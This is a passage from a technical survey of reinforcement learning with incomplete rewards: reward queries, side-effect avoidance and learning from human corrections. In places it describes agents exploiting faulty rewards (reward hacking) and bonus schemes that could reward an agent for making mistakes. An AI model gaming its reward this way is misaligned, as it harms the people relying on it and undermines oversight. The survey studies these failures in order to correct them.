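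The new algorithm did better than the earlier exploration method in 43 of 48 test environments and about equally well in the other five. In an additional test, some states had a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid these states, even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5 percent of the time. The earlier method kept visiting them because its initial guesses about their rewards were random and were never corrected. Starting with pessimistic guesses would have fixed this.

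In this test, the new algorithm needed 30 percent fewer steps on average when it started with information about how the monitor works. A designer who can tell the agent when the supervisor is available should therefore do so.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

All these methods for monitored problems keep a separate record for every state, so what the agent learns about one plant in a house does not help it with another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead train a neural network on the rewards the agent sees and use the network's predictions in place of the missing rewards. They test this with a robot that waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

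In the first experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward, with 0.2 deducted for each request. When the researchers replaced hidden rewards with predictions, the robot soon learned to water the plants properly and stopped asking. Two other methods left it dependent on a supervisor it no longer needed. When the researchers replaced hidden rewards with zero, the robot never stopped asking, because watering a dry plant seemed to be worth 0.8 if it asked and nothing if it didn't. When they discarded the steps with hidden rewards, the robot kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

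In the second experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because plants on the right might need different treatment. But they looked and behaved like the plants on the left, and the robot watered both halves almost equally well. Its prediction error where rewards were hidden was 1.004 times the error where they were visible.

The researchers then added cacti to the right half, with a loss of 1 point for watering one. The robot had never seen the reward for watering a cactus, and it watered cacti about as often as plants, although the two looked different to it. The ratio of errors rose to about two billion. No reward here is above 1 or below -1, so the ratio must be that large mostly because the error on the visible rewards was tiny, but the robot was plainly wrong about the cacti.

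To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks from different random starting points. These networks tend to give similar outputs for familiar plants and different outputs for unfamiliar ones. While learning its policy, the robot repeatedly sampled ten of the networks and improved its performance according to the lowest of their scores, or the average of the lowest five.

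This time the robot could see the rewards for plants and cacti in the left half, while the right half also contained five new types of plant. When the robot relied on a single network, it watered one new type, whose features were the opposite of a cactus's, about four times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants on the left. Using the worst case across ten networks cut this by 81 percent, and the robot still watered ordinary plants more often than before. It never watered two of the new types under any policy. This suggests that the networks had learned to associate those types' features with cacti or bare floor. Caution about harmful actions would not help a new plant that needed water.

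## Asking about what the reward leaves out

A robot that doesn't know whether to water an unfamiliar plant could ask its owner. But no owner wants to answer questions about every plant, floor and door in the house, so the robot has to work out which gaps in its reward could change its plan.

### Narrowing down the possible rewards

Regan and Boutilier represent the agent's knowledge as a set of feasible rewards, usually a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state. The maximum regret of a policy π is the most it could lose, over all rewards r in the set, compared with the best policy for r:

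MR(π) = max_r [ max_π′ V(π′, r) − V(π, r) ].

The minimax-regret policy minimises the maximum regret. If the minimum is 2, no other policy can be better by more than 2, whichever feasible reward is correct. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition for problems where the transitions may also be uncertain.

Suppose a household robot has time for one job and knows only roughly what each is worth to its owner.

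| Job | Possible reward | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 4 to 10 | 3 |
| Vacuum the hall | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| Sort the garage | −4 to 4 | 14 |

Cleaning the kitchen gives up at most 3 points, when the kitchen is worth 4 and the hall 7. A robot that maximised its worst-case reward would vacuum the hall, because that guarantees 5 points, but it could give up 5 points. If the robot has to commit to one job, it should therefore clean the kitchen. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalises a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward.

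The robot can also ask a bound query, such as "Is cleaning the kitchen worth at least 7?", which splits the interval from 4 to 10 in half. If the answer is yes, the kitchen is certainly the best choice, and the maximum regret is zero even though the robot still doesn't know the exact reward. If the answer is no, the robot should switch to the hall, with a maximum regret of 2. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing such questions as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

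They compared two rules for choosing what to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest interval, which here is the garage. Asking about the garage would waste a question, because it can't be worth more than the hall. The second rule multiplies the width of each interval by how often the agent would collect that reward, either under its current policy or under the alternative policy that could outperform it by the most. This rule picks the kitchen.

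In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second rule found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average. Proving that the policy was optimal took more questions, but fewer than 100. At that point, the intervals still had 68 percent of their original total length. The widest-interval rule reduced them to 16 percent but lowered regret more slowly, because it used questions on rewards that didn't affect the choice of policy. A designer can't stop the questions as soon as the policy is good enough, because the agent knows only the maximum regret, which falls later than the true loss.

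In a larger problem, an agent divided computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the agent asked about only 12 percent of the 900 combinations of state and action. Regan and Boutilier assumed that every answer was correct. A single wrong answer would remove the true reward from the set, and the guarantee would no longer apply to it.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, narrow down a person's preferences with comparisons instead of bounds. They ask people to compare the overall results of policies for allocating donor hearts, including survival after a transplant and deaths on the waiting list. They assume each person values a weighted sum of these results, so every answer rules out some weights. For example, if two objectives have weights w and 1 − w, someone who prefers scores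 of (3, 1) to (1, 2) must have w above 1/3.

Asking about results also avoids a problem Regan and Boutilier left open, that people may rate a state highly only because of what it leads to. Participants in the heart study answered about 40 questions each on average. A policy optimised for their combined weights achieved 95 percent of the best value possible with hindsight, compared with 66 percent for the current US policy. Both percentages use the learned weights to measure success, so they aren't separate evidence that people would prefer the new policy.

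The weighted sum is a strong assumption, but some structure is necessary. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we assume only that two people never find more of an objective worse, finding the best outcome for both can take exponentially more information as the number of objectives grows.

### Permission to change things

If the designer forgot the carpet, it has no interval to narrow. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from the things a robot could change. They describe a house by features, such as whether a carpet is clean, where a box stands and whether a door is open. Some features are free to change and others are locked, but most are unknown. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the person gives permission to change it.

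In Zhang and colleagues' example, the robot can reach the switch by crossing the carpet or by going through an inner door, after moving one of two boxes or walking around them. They rank these routes but don't give them values, so suppose the routes have the following values and that a long detour changes nothing.

| Route | What it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
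| Past box 1 | Box 1, inner door | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, inner door | 7 |
| Around the boxes | Inner door | 4 |
| Long detour | Nothing | 2 |

The house also has a third box and another door, but the robot needn't ask about them because no sensible plan would change them. It identifies the features that matter by planning repeatedly. With no restrictions, it would cross the carpet, so the carpet matters. If it rules out the carpet and plans again, it finds the route past box 1, so that box and the inner door matter too. It continues until no new features appear. The four relevant features can be locked or free in 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan for only five.

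Suppose the robot may ask one question about two features. Zhang and colleagues define the regret of a question as how much better the route could have been with another question of the same size. The robot should choose the question whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Features in the question | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and inner door | Only box 1 and the door are free | 8 − 4 = 4 |
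| Carpet and box 1 | Only box 1 and the door are free | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Box 1 and inner door | Only the carpet is free | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Box 1 and box 2 | Only the carpet is free | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door.

This choice ignores how likely the owner is to agree. If the carpet has a 5 percent chance of being free, and box 1 and the door each have a 90 percent chance, asking about the carpet and the door gives an average value of 4.1, while asking about box 1 and the door gives 7.0. Minimax regret is useful when nobody can estimate these chances, but otherwise it wastes information.

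Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each. It found the same questions as an exhaustive search but took less time. Its advantage over a quick greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, and almost disappeared when the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

They also considered conditional permission, such as being allowed to open a door if the robot closes it afterwards. With the greedy method, the robot then used both parts of its question to ask about the door. With the minimax-regret method, it asked about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open helps little.

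### Finding a safe route or proving there is none

If something blocks the detour, the robot may have no route that it knows to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) look for the questions that lead most quickly to a safe policy or to a proof that none exists. Here the robot does use a probability that each feature is free.

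In this version of the house, the robot can no longer walk around the boxes. It can reach the switch if the carpet is free, or if the inner door and at least one box are free. It can give up as soon as it learns that the carpet and the door are both locked, since every route needs one or the other.

To prove that no safe route exists, the robot needs to find a locked feature on every route. To find a safe route, it needs to find a free feature in every blocking set, which is a minimal group of features that would close off every route if all the features in it were locked. In this house, one blocking set is the carpet and the door, and the other is the carpet and both boxes. The robot scores each possible question by its expected progress towards both outcomes.

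A simpler layout shows why both outcomes matter. Suppose two routes pass through the same door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box are each free with probability 0.6. A robot that focuses on the route most likely to be safe asks about the carpet or the box first and needs 2.24 questions on average. A robot that asks about the door first needs 1.7, because half the time the door is locked, which rules out both routes and ends the search.

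The progress score ranks the door first here, but its ranking can be poor. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and the carpet and box with probability 0.1 each, the score still ranks the door first. Starting with the door takes 2.71 questions on average, while starting with the carpet takes 2.09, since the carpet and box will probably both be locked. A second score, which is slower to compute, ranks the carpet first because it also includes the estimated probability that a safe route exists. In random grids with 10 to 14 carpets, using either score took close to the fewest questions possible. Computing the optimal question took 41 seconds with 14 carpets, much longer than computing either score.

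Telling the owner that a task cannot be done safely is useful, because the owner can then relax a restriction. But the rule behind the proof can be far too strict. Suppose a route changes five features, each with a 95 percent chance of being free to change, and changing a locked one does 1 point of harm. The expected harm is 0.25 points. A robot wastes its owner's time if it takes a detour that loses 6 points, or asks five questions, to avoid this harm. If each violation did 100 points of harm, the expected harm would be 25 points and the caution would be justified.

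### Learning a penalty for side effects

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, criticise the stricter methods because they stop when damage is unavoidable. If a rug covers the whole floor, a robot can't push a box across the room without dirtying the rug, but the owner may still want the box moved. Their robot learns a penalty for side effects and keeps it separate from the task reward. The designer sets a slack, the largest acceptable loss in task performance, and the robot picks the least harmful policy within that limit.

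If harmless routes exist, the robot can calculate how much slack it needs. It subtracts the value of the best plan without harmful actions from the value of the best plan with all actions available. If the direct route takes 20 steps and the route around the rug takes 23, the slack is 3 steps (ignoring discounting). The designer doesn't have to convert rug damage into minutes, but still has to decide whether three extra steps are acceptable.

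Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated tasks on 15-by-15 grids. In one, a robot pushed a box past rugs, and in the other, a car drove through puddles, sometimes near pedestrians.

| Feedback | What the person provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | A number for a randomly chosen action | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Approval | Yes or no to a randomly chosen action | A refusal doesn't show how bad the action is |
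| Correction | A better action when the robot is about to do harm | The person has to watch all the time |
| Demonstration | Complete examples of the task | The robot learns nothing about other states |

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced the damage considerably with 500 samples, while more demonstrations did not always help. Giving corrections takes more effort than the number of samples suggests, because the person has to supervise the robot even when there is nothing to correct. Most owners would answer fewer than 500 questions about one room.

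When damage was unavoidable, strict approval did worse, because the robot couldn't pick out the milder side effects.

### Choosing where and how to ask

Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot change the format of its questions as it learns. It first groups similar states, such as those with a vase on a carpet. It then asks more questions in the groups where earlier answers differed most from its predictions. For each round of questions, it chooses the format f with the highest value of

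ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) ).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the cost of that format, t is the round number, and n_f is the number of answers the robot has received in that format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second term makes the robot more likely to try formats it has rarely used.

Anand and Saisubramanian call V_f the information gain, but they calculate it as the mismatch between the person's feedback and the robot's predictions after the robot has learned from that feedback, so the formula favours formats with a low V_f. Suppose approval has a 90 percent chance of an answer, a cost of 1 and a mismatch of 0.5, so its first term is 1.8. A correction has a 60 percent chance of an answer, a cost of 3 and a mismatch of 0.1, so its first term is 2. The robot may therefore prefer corrections, even though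 they require more effort and the person is less likely to give them.

In four simulated tasks, the method caused no more damage than the alternatives. But in the task with vases, its average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew the penalties from the start. The gap between 63 and 54 suggests that some of the extra detours were unnecessary. The simulated people always answered correctly, and the robot knew in advance how much effort each format would require from them.

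### When the person misunderstands the robot

A stated reward can also fail because the person is wrong about what the robot can do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state. If the person has mixed them up, any reward that looks right to them will make the robot press the wrong switch. No reward works in both the person's model and the real one, so asking for more details about the reward can't solve the problem.

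The robot therefore asks about outcomes, choosing questions such as "Do I need to avoid this state?" and "Do I need to visit it?"

1. Using the person's model of the task, it finds the policies that would be optimal for the stated reward.
2. It treats states that none of these policies visit as possibly forbidden, and states that all of them visit as possible goals.
3. It looks for a policy that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals in the real environment.
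4. If there is no such policy, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, and then tries again.

A robot can use a person's model of the environment to find what the person left out of the reward because it seemed impossible. For example, someone who doesn't expect a robot to climb onto a table won't include a penalty for it. No optimal policy in that person's model visits the table, so the robot will stay off it or ask.

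In five kinds of grid world, the robot needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task and its size. It needed the most on a grid of 121 squares. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan guarantee that their method violates none. However, their equations only require the robot to visit each goal at least zero times, which is always true, so a working program needs a positive minimum.

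The guarantee also depends on the person having foreseen every optimal policy. Suppose a designer knows the layout of the house but overlooks that the fastest route crosses the carpet. Because an optimal policy in her own model crosses it, the robot concludes that she doesn't mind and never asks. The method can correct false beliefs about the robot, but it treats this kind of oversight as permission. The robot also has to know the person's model in advance, and learning it would take some effort.

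### Repairing the stated reward

Instead of asking about individual states, an agent can show a person what its reward leads to. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction g for each move:

repaired reward = stated reward + g.

The agent trains on the repaired reward, and a person compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. The agent updates g to fit these comparisons and trains again. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as it behaves differently enough to make the agent's mistakes visible.

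The update uses a standard model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the runs' total rewards. Suppose the stated reward gives 10 to a run across a carpet and 7 to a reference run around it, and the person prefers the second. Under the stated reward, this answer had a probability of only 5 percent. The agent could raise that to 95 percent by either subtracting 6 from the first run's reward or adding 6 to the second's.

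Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties that encourage the agent to subtract from the stated reward rather than add to it. One discourages any correction when the stated reward already ranked the two runs correctly. The other discourages changes to the reward for the preferred run when it didn't. The researchers assume that stated rewards usually go wrong by making some bad behaviour too attractive. If the agent raised the reward for everything in the reference run, it would learn to copy that run's mistakes. Both penalties fade during training, in case the assumption is false.

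The experiments tested the method on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, an agent set pandemic restrictions using a reward that left out the political damage they caused, and it kept strict lockdowns in place when few people were infected. In another, an agent gave insulin to a diabetes patient using a reward that put low treatment costs ahead of health. The other two tasks involved motorway traffic and watering tomatoes.

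After two rounds of corrections, the method beat every alternative in three tasks and matched the best alternative in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat the alternatives in all four tasks and also beat the reference policies. Learning a reward from comparisons alone needed more answers and was less stable. Removing the two penalties made the results worse in every task, so comparing runs with a reference policy wasn't enough by itself.

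A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons. A real person would have to compare entire runs, and a run in the insulin task contains 5,760 steps. In that task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again, so the person might have to keep checking it. The method also has no query cost and doesn't decide when another comparison stops being worthwhile. The agent has to behave badly before anyone can object, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in the owner's home.

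### What the agent cannot represent

None of these methods can reliably correct a reward for something that is missing from the agent's description of the world. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing floor type from the information their box-pushing robot learned from. The robot still received feedback about damage to rugs but could no longer connect that feedback to rugs, and it became worse at avoiding damage.

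Feedback can then be useless or worse. Suppose each push of the box has a penalty of 10 over a rug and none over bare floor, and a fifth of the pushes that get feedback are over rugs. A robot that can't tell rugs from bare floor learns an average penalty of 2 for every push. If it can take a direct route of 10 pushes, four of them over a rug, or a route of 14 pushes around the rug, it expects penalties of 20 and 28 and takes the direct route, although the true penalties are 40 and 0. More feedback of the same kind would only make it more certain of the average.

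Strict caution doesn't solve this, because a robot can treat only the features on its list as locked. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that may escape through an open door. If the list includes the door but not the cat, the robot will ask whether it may open the door. The owner may agree, assuming that any sensible helper would close it again. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that the person understands the features the same way the robot does.

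Adding more features makes such gaps less likely but makes the questions harder to choose. In the worst case, the number of plans the 2018 permission method must calculate doubles with each additional relevant feature. When Mechergui and Sreedharan ran it on their grid worlds with every feature unknown, it solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a method for preventing damage by changing the robot's surroundings, which is sometimes easier. A person looks at examples of the robot's planned routes and makes small changes, such as moving a table or removing a rug. The person picks the change for which the damage prevented minus the effort required is greatest, and the robot then plans again. This can work even if the robot has no representation of rugs, but the person has to notice from the planned routes that the robot could damage the rug.

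## Learning from actions that a person corrects

A person who sees a robot heading for a rug can take the controls and steer the robot around it. The robot then needs a rule for learning from the correction.

### Five uses of a correction

Let a_r be the robot's action in state s, and a_h the action the person replaces it with. Let Q(s, a) be the robot's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. Researchers use corrections in five main ways, and each relies on the person for something different.

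| Use | Update | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Execute and store | Learn Q(s, a_h) from the reward that follows | Corrections often lead somewhere useful |
| Imitate | Make a_h more probable in s | a_h is close to the best action |
| Require a higher value | Raise Q(s, a_h) above the value of every other action | a_h is the best action |
| Treat as a preference | Make a_h more probable relative to a_r | a_h is better than a_r |
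| Penalise the intervention | Give the step before it a reward of −1 | The person steps in when the robot acts badly |

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robot arms and stores the corrections people make during training. When a person corrects the robot, it carries out the person's action and learns from the result as it would from any other experience. The system reached a 100 percent success rate on nearly all the tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

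With this approach, the task reward determines whether the robot keeps a correction, so a poor correction does little lasting harm. But a reward that omits the rug can also lead the robot to discard a good correction. The short route earns 10 and the person's detour earns 7, so the robot learns to prefer the short route. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that successful runs with interventions contain steps of very different quality, and that training on all of them in the same way can give credit to the wrong steps.

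Imitation doesn't need a reward. The robot minimises −log π(a_h | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that its task policy chooses action a. It can therefore learn to go round the rug, but it also copies the person's mistakes and can't discover better actions. In the HIL-SERL experiments, robots trained by imitation needed more frequent corrections, and the total time people spent correcting them did not necessarily fall.

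A robot that learns values can instead require the person's action to have the highest one. It minimises the margin loss,

max_a [ Q(s, a) + ℓ(a_h, a) ] − Q(s, a_h),

where ℓ is 0 for the person's action and a fixed margin C for every other action. If crossing the rug has an estimated value of 10, going round has 7 and C is 0.05, the loss is 3.05. It reaches zero when going round is ahead by 0.05. The person may only have meant that their action was better than the robot's, but this loss puts it ahead of every alternative.

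Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, make the weaker assumption. They treat the two actions as a comparison and minimise

−log σ( β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_r | s) ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β is a positive constant. Suppose β is 1 and the robot chooses its own action 80 percent of the time and the person's 20 percent. The loss is then 1.61, and swapping the two probabilities reduces it to 0.22. Only the ratio matters, so the robot could also reduce the loss while making both actions rare. Cai and colleagues add an imitation loss, which works against this.

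Cai and colleagues also apply each comparison to states that the robot has not reached. Their system predicts where the robot would go if it kept repeating its action a_r, and shows this path to the person. If the person intervenes, the system assumes that they would also prefer their correction a_h in the next L predicted states. If L is small, the robot learns nothing about dangers further along the path, but if L is large, some labels will be wrong, because a driver who steers left before an obstacle would not keep steering left after passing it. Both kinds of error appear in the bound they prove on how far the robot can fall short of the person.

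It is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains the agent using when the person steps in. The reward is −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The paper's example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car trained to avoid interventions would learn to stay out of such situations, rather than learning to brake late by copying the driver.

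A robot should accept the penalty for asking a person when it needs help, but in RLIF each intervention represents a mistake, so the robot should try to avoid all interventions. The weakness of RLIF is that it gives the robot no reason to avoid mistakes the person doesn't notice.

Luo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the robot's loss compared with the best policy is at most

min{ V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp } + δε/(1 − γ).

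V* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the policy the person corrects with, and V_ref is the value of the policy they use to judge the robot. The person steps in when the robot's action is worse by more than δ, and ε measures how often the robot's choices differ from the person's. The corresponding bound for imitation contains only V* − V_exp. If V* is 10, V_ref is 9 and V_exp is 5, the first term is 1 for RLIF and 5 for imitation.

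RLIF's performance on a simulated two-legged walker depended heavily on when the expert intervened. The simulated expert walked badly, scoring about 20 on a scale where 100 is the reference score, but it used a separate value function to judge when to intervene. With these interventions, RLIF scored 103 and imitation scored 12. When the expert intervened at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 19. After 20 minutes with a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg every time.

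### What people's corrections look like

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked some of these assumptions by recording eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks. They trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge about 40,000 steps of human control.

People tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress, much as SPARQ's trigger does. The robot's latest action was hardly worse at those moments than at others, which contradicts the timing model in Luo and colleagues' simulations. But the participants' task was to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, so the study's protocol may explain part of this result.

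The corrections were often poor. After a typical corrective action, reaching the goal would take 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in complete demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. Each participant's actions were better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of cases. By this measure, a method that treats every correction as a preference for the person's action would learn the wrong preference at least 30 percent of the time.

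The measure assumes that the task reward is complete. It would count a detour that protected a rug as a bad correction, because the detour delays reaching the goal. This probably matters little for picking up and placing objects, but the measure could be misleading in a house.

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus b to every step that the person controls, and keeps two estimates of value:

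- the task estimate learns from r + γQ_task(s′, a′);
- the optimistic estimate learns from r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′) when the person is in control, and without b otherwise.

The robot chooses actions mainly by the optimistic estimate, with a small imitation term. Both estimates use Q_task to value future steps, which keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. With a single estimate, a bonus of 0.5 and γ = 0.99 could raise the estimated value of the mistake that made the person step in by up to 0.495. The robot would then have a reason to make mistakes, as it does when the effective reward includes a bonus for every correction. In simulations, success fell as the bonus grew with a single estimate, but stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with two.

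As the robot needs less help, steps with a bonus become a smaller share of its experience, and the task reward has more influence on what the robot learns. This is good if the reward is complete, but if the reward does not account for the rug, the robot may go back to crossing it, and the person will have to intervene again.

Four people then trained robots with six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the alternatives. HIL-SERL's approach and RLIF did not learn the tasks within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Both had succeeded on real robots in earlier work, so their failure here may reflect the short training runs more than the methods' eventual limits.

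### Corrections combined with a proxy reward

A robot that stores corrections without imitating them depends on the reward being right, while imitation alone works only if the person is right. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) use both the corrections and the reward, assuming that the two usually go wrong in different situations. Their method, ICoPro, repeats three phases.

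1. **Data collection.** The agent acts and records the proxy reward. A person then looks at short segments of its behaviour, 10 steps long in a driving task and 25 in Atari games. In each segment they can give a better action for one step, or pass if nothing needs correcting.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The agent trains on all the corrections so far, using the margin loss, until its preferred action matches 98 percent of them.
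3. **Propagation.** The agent trains on the proxy reward and the corrections together, which spreads the effect of each correction to other states.

The person sees each segment after the agent has acted, so a correction changes what the agent tries in the next round but can't prevent damage in the current one.

The loss in the propagation phase is

L₁ + L_n + 0.5·M_person + 0.5·M_pseudo.

L₁ is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r̃ + γ max_a′ Q̄(s′, a′), where r̃ is the proxy reward and Q̄ is an older copy of the agent's network. L_n is similar but adds up several steps of proxy reward, usually 20, before using an estimate. M_person is the margin loss on the corrections. M_pseudo is the margin loss on states without corrections, where the action with the highest Q̄ value replaces the person's answer. These pseudo-labels keep the policy from changing too quickly, though they contain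 no new information from the person.

As a simplified example of conflicting signals, suppose squared losses pull the value of crossing towards 10 and the value of going round towards 7, and the margin loss has weight w. Minimising the total loss lowers the value of crossing by w/2 and raises the value of going round by w/2, so the robot goes round only if w is above 3. A badly wrong proxy reward can therefore override a correction. ICoPro makes this less likely by drawing equally large batches from the corrections and from the agent's much larger store of experience, so it uses each correction far more often than an ordinary step.

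Jiang and colleagues tested the method on highway driving and ten Atari games, with corrections for at most 1 percent of steps. A trained program gave the corrections in most tests. The proxy reward in the games recorded only whether points went up or down. In Hero, for example, rescuing a miner is worth 1,000 points and shooting a creature 50, but the agent received 1 for either. The table gives average scores with the larger number of corrections.

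| Game | Corrections | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | Both (ICoPro) | Labelling program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2,000 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Seaquest | 8,000 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Alien | 8,000 | 1,320 | 2,067 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 16,000 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

Using both signals was clearly better in most games, although imitating ICoPro's complete set of corrections did equally well in Alien. The number of corrections mattered much more in some games than in others. In Boxing, ICoPro scored 61.4 with only 500 corrections. In Hero, halving the corrections to 8,000 reduced its score to 17,863, below the score with the proxy reward alone. The labelling program corrected the step with the largest expected gain in each segment, which a person may not be able to find.

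In the highway task, the researchers varied the proxy reward from a detailed one covering speed, lane changes and crashes to one that only penalised crashes. Agents that learned from the proxy reward alone were unstable and often settled on poor driving. Agents that also received 1,500 corrections performed nearly as well as the labelling program, whichever proxy they used.

ICoPro's performance also held up when fewer than 25 percent of the corrections were random actions. When half were random, it still did considerably better than the labeller that made those errors. Consistently poor corrections were harder to overcome. When a weaker player chose both where and how to correct, ICoPro usually still did better than that player, but more corrections tended to make the result worse. Random errors partly cancel out, but further corrections reinforce a labeller's consistent mistakes.

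People gave 500 corrections in each of two further tests. In the highway test, the reward only penalised crashes, but people were told to make the car drive as fast as possible without crashing. The trained car averaged a speed of 29, in a range of 19 to 30, which Jiang and colleagues could never achieve with that reward alone. The corrections supplied the preference for speed that the reward left out. The car still crashed in 22 percent of runs, compared with 41 percent for a car that only imitated the same corrections.

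In each round, the method asks the person about a fixed number of randomly chosen segments. It has no penalty for queries, so it doesn't compare the benefit of another correction with the time it takes the person.

### Watching for mistakes or waiting to be asked

In a human-gated method, the person watches and decides when to take over. In a robot-gated method, the robot decides when to ask.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) presents a human-gated driving method based on DAgger, an earlier method in which the learner drives part of the time and the expert says what they would have done. In the version of DAgger used for comparison, a weighted coin toss at each moment determined whether the car followed the learner or the expert. Kelly and colleagues argue that this switching feels like a delay in the controls, which can make a driver overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the driver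 takes the wheel when the car seems unsafe and keeps full control until they hand it back. The car stores and imitates only what the driver does during these recoveries.

On a real car with simulated obstacles, the method had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger and plain imitation each had one collision, and DAgger left the road once while plain imitation left it six times. The test was small, and Kelly and colleagues regard it only as a reason for further testing. They also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

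HG-DAgger also records the learner's uncertainty whenever the driver takes over. This uncertainty, called "doubt", is high when the learner's several neural networks disagree. The method treats a situation as dangerous if doubt exceeds its average over the last quarter of interventions. In simulation, cars that started above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess the finished policy and suggested that it could later be used to hand over control automatically.

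ThriftyDAgger, from Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, is a robot-gated method. The robot asks for help if either of two measures is high:

- **Novelty** is the disagreement between several copies of the robot's policy, each trained on a different sample of the person's actions.
- **Risk** is 1 minus the estimated, discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal.

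Risk matters because a familiar situation can still be difficult. For example, threading a ring over a peg requires precision even when the robot has seen the peg many times.

The designer chooses a target frequency α for interventions. The threshold for each measure is its (1 − α) quantile over the states the robot has visited, so with α = 0.01 the robot asks for help in the most novel 1 percent of states and the riskiest 1 percent. These can be different states, so the total can reach 2 percent. In one experiment, novelty triggered a request in 1.15 percent of steps and risk in 0.79 percent. The robot takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median. This makes interventions longer but less frequent.

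Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

B = C·(L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, L is the time needed to switch attention to the robot and back, and I is the number of actions per intervention. The table gives averages per successful training run in a simulated task with a ring and a peg.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Success without help after training |
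|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

With ThriftyDAgger, the person took control less often than with HG-DAgger but had to take more than twice as many actions. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch of control takes more than about 38 time steps. But the formula doesn't count the effort of watching the robot, and with HG-DAgger the person also watched it take 97 actions of its own per run. If watching one step takes a quarter as much effort as controlling one, ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden even when switching takes no time.

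Watching robots can take up much of a person's time. In a study with ten people and three simulated robots, people using HG-DAgger acted in an average of 198 of each session's 350 time steps and only watched in the other 152. With ThriftyDAgger, they could play a card-matching game until a robot asked for help.

| | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
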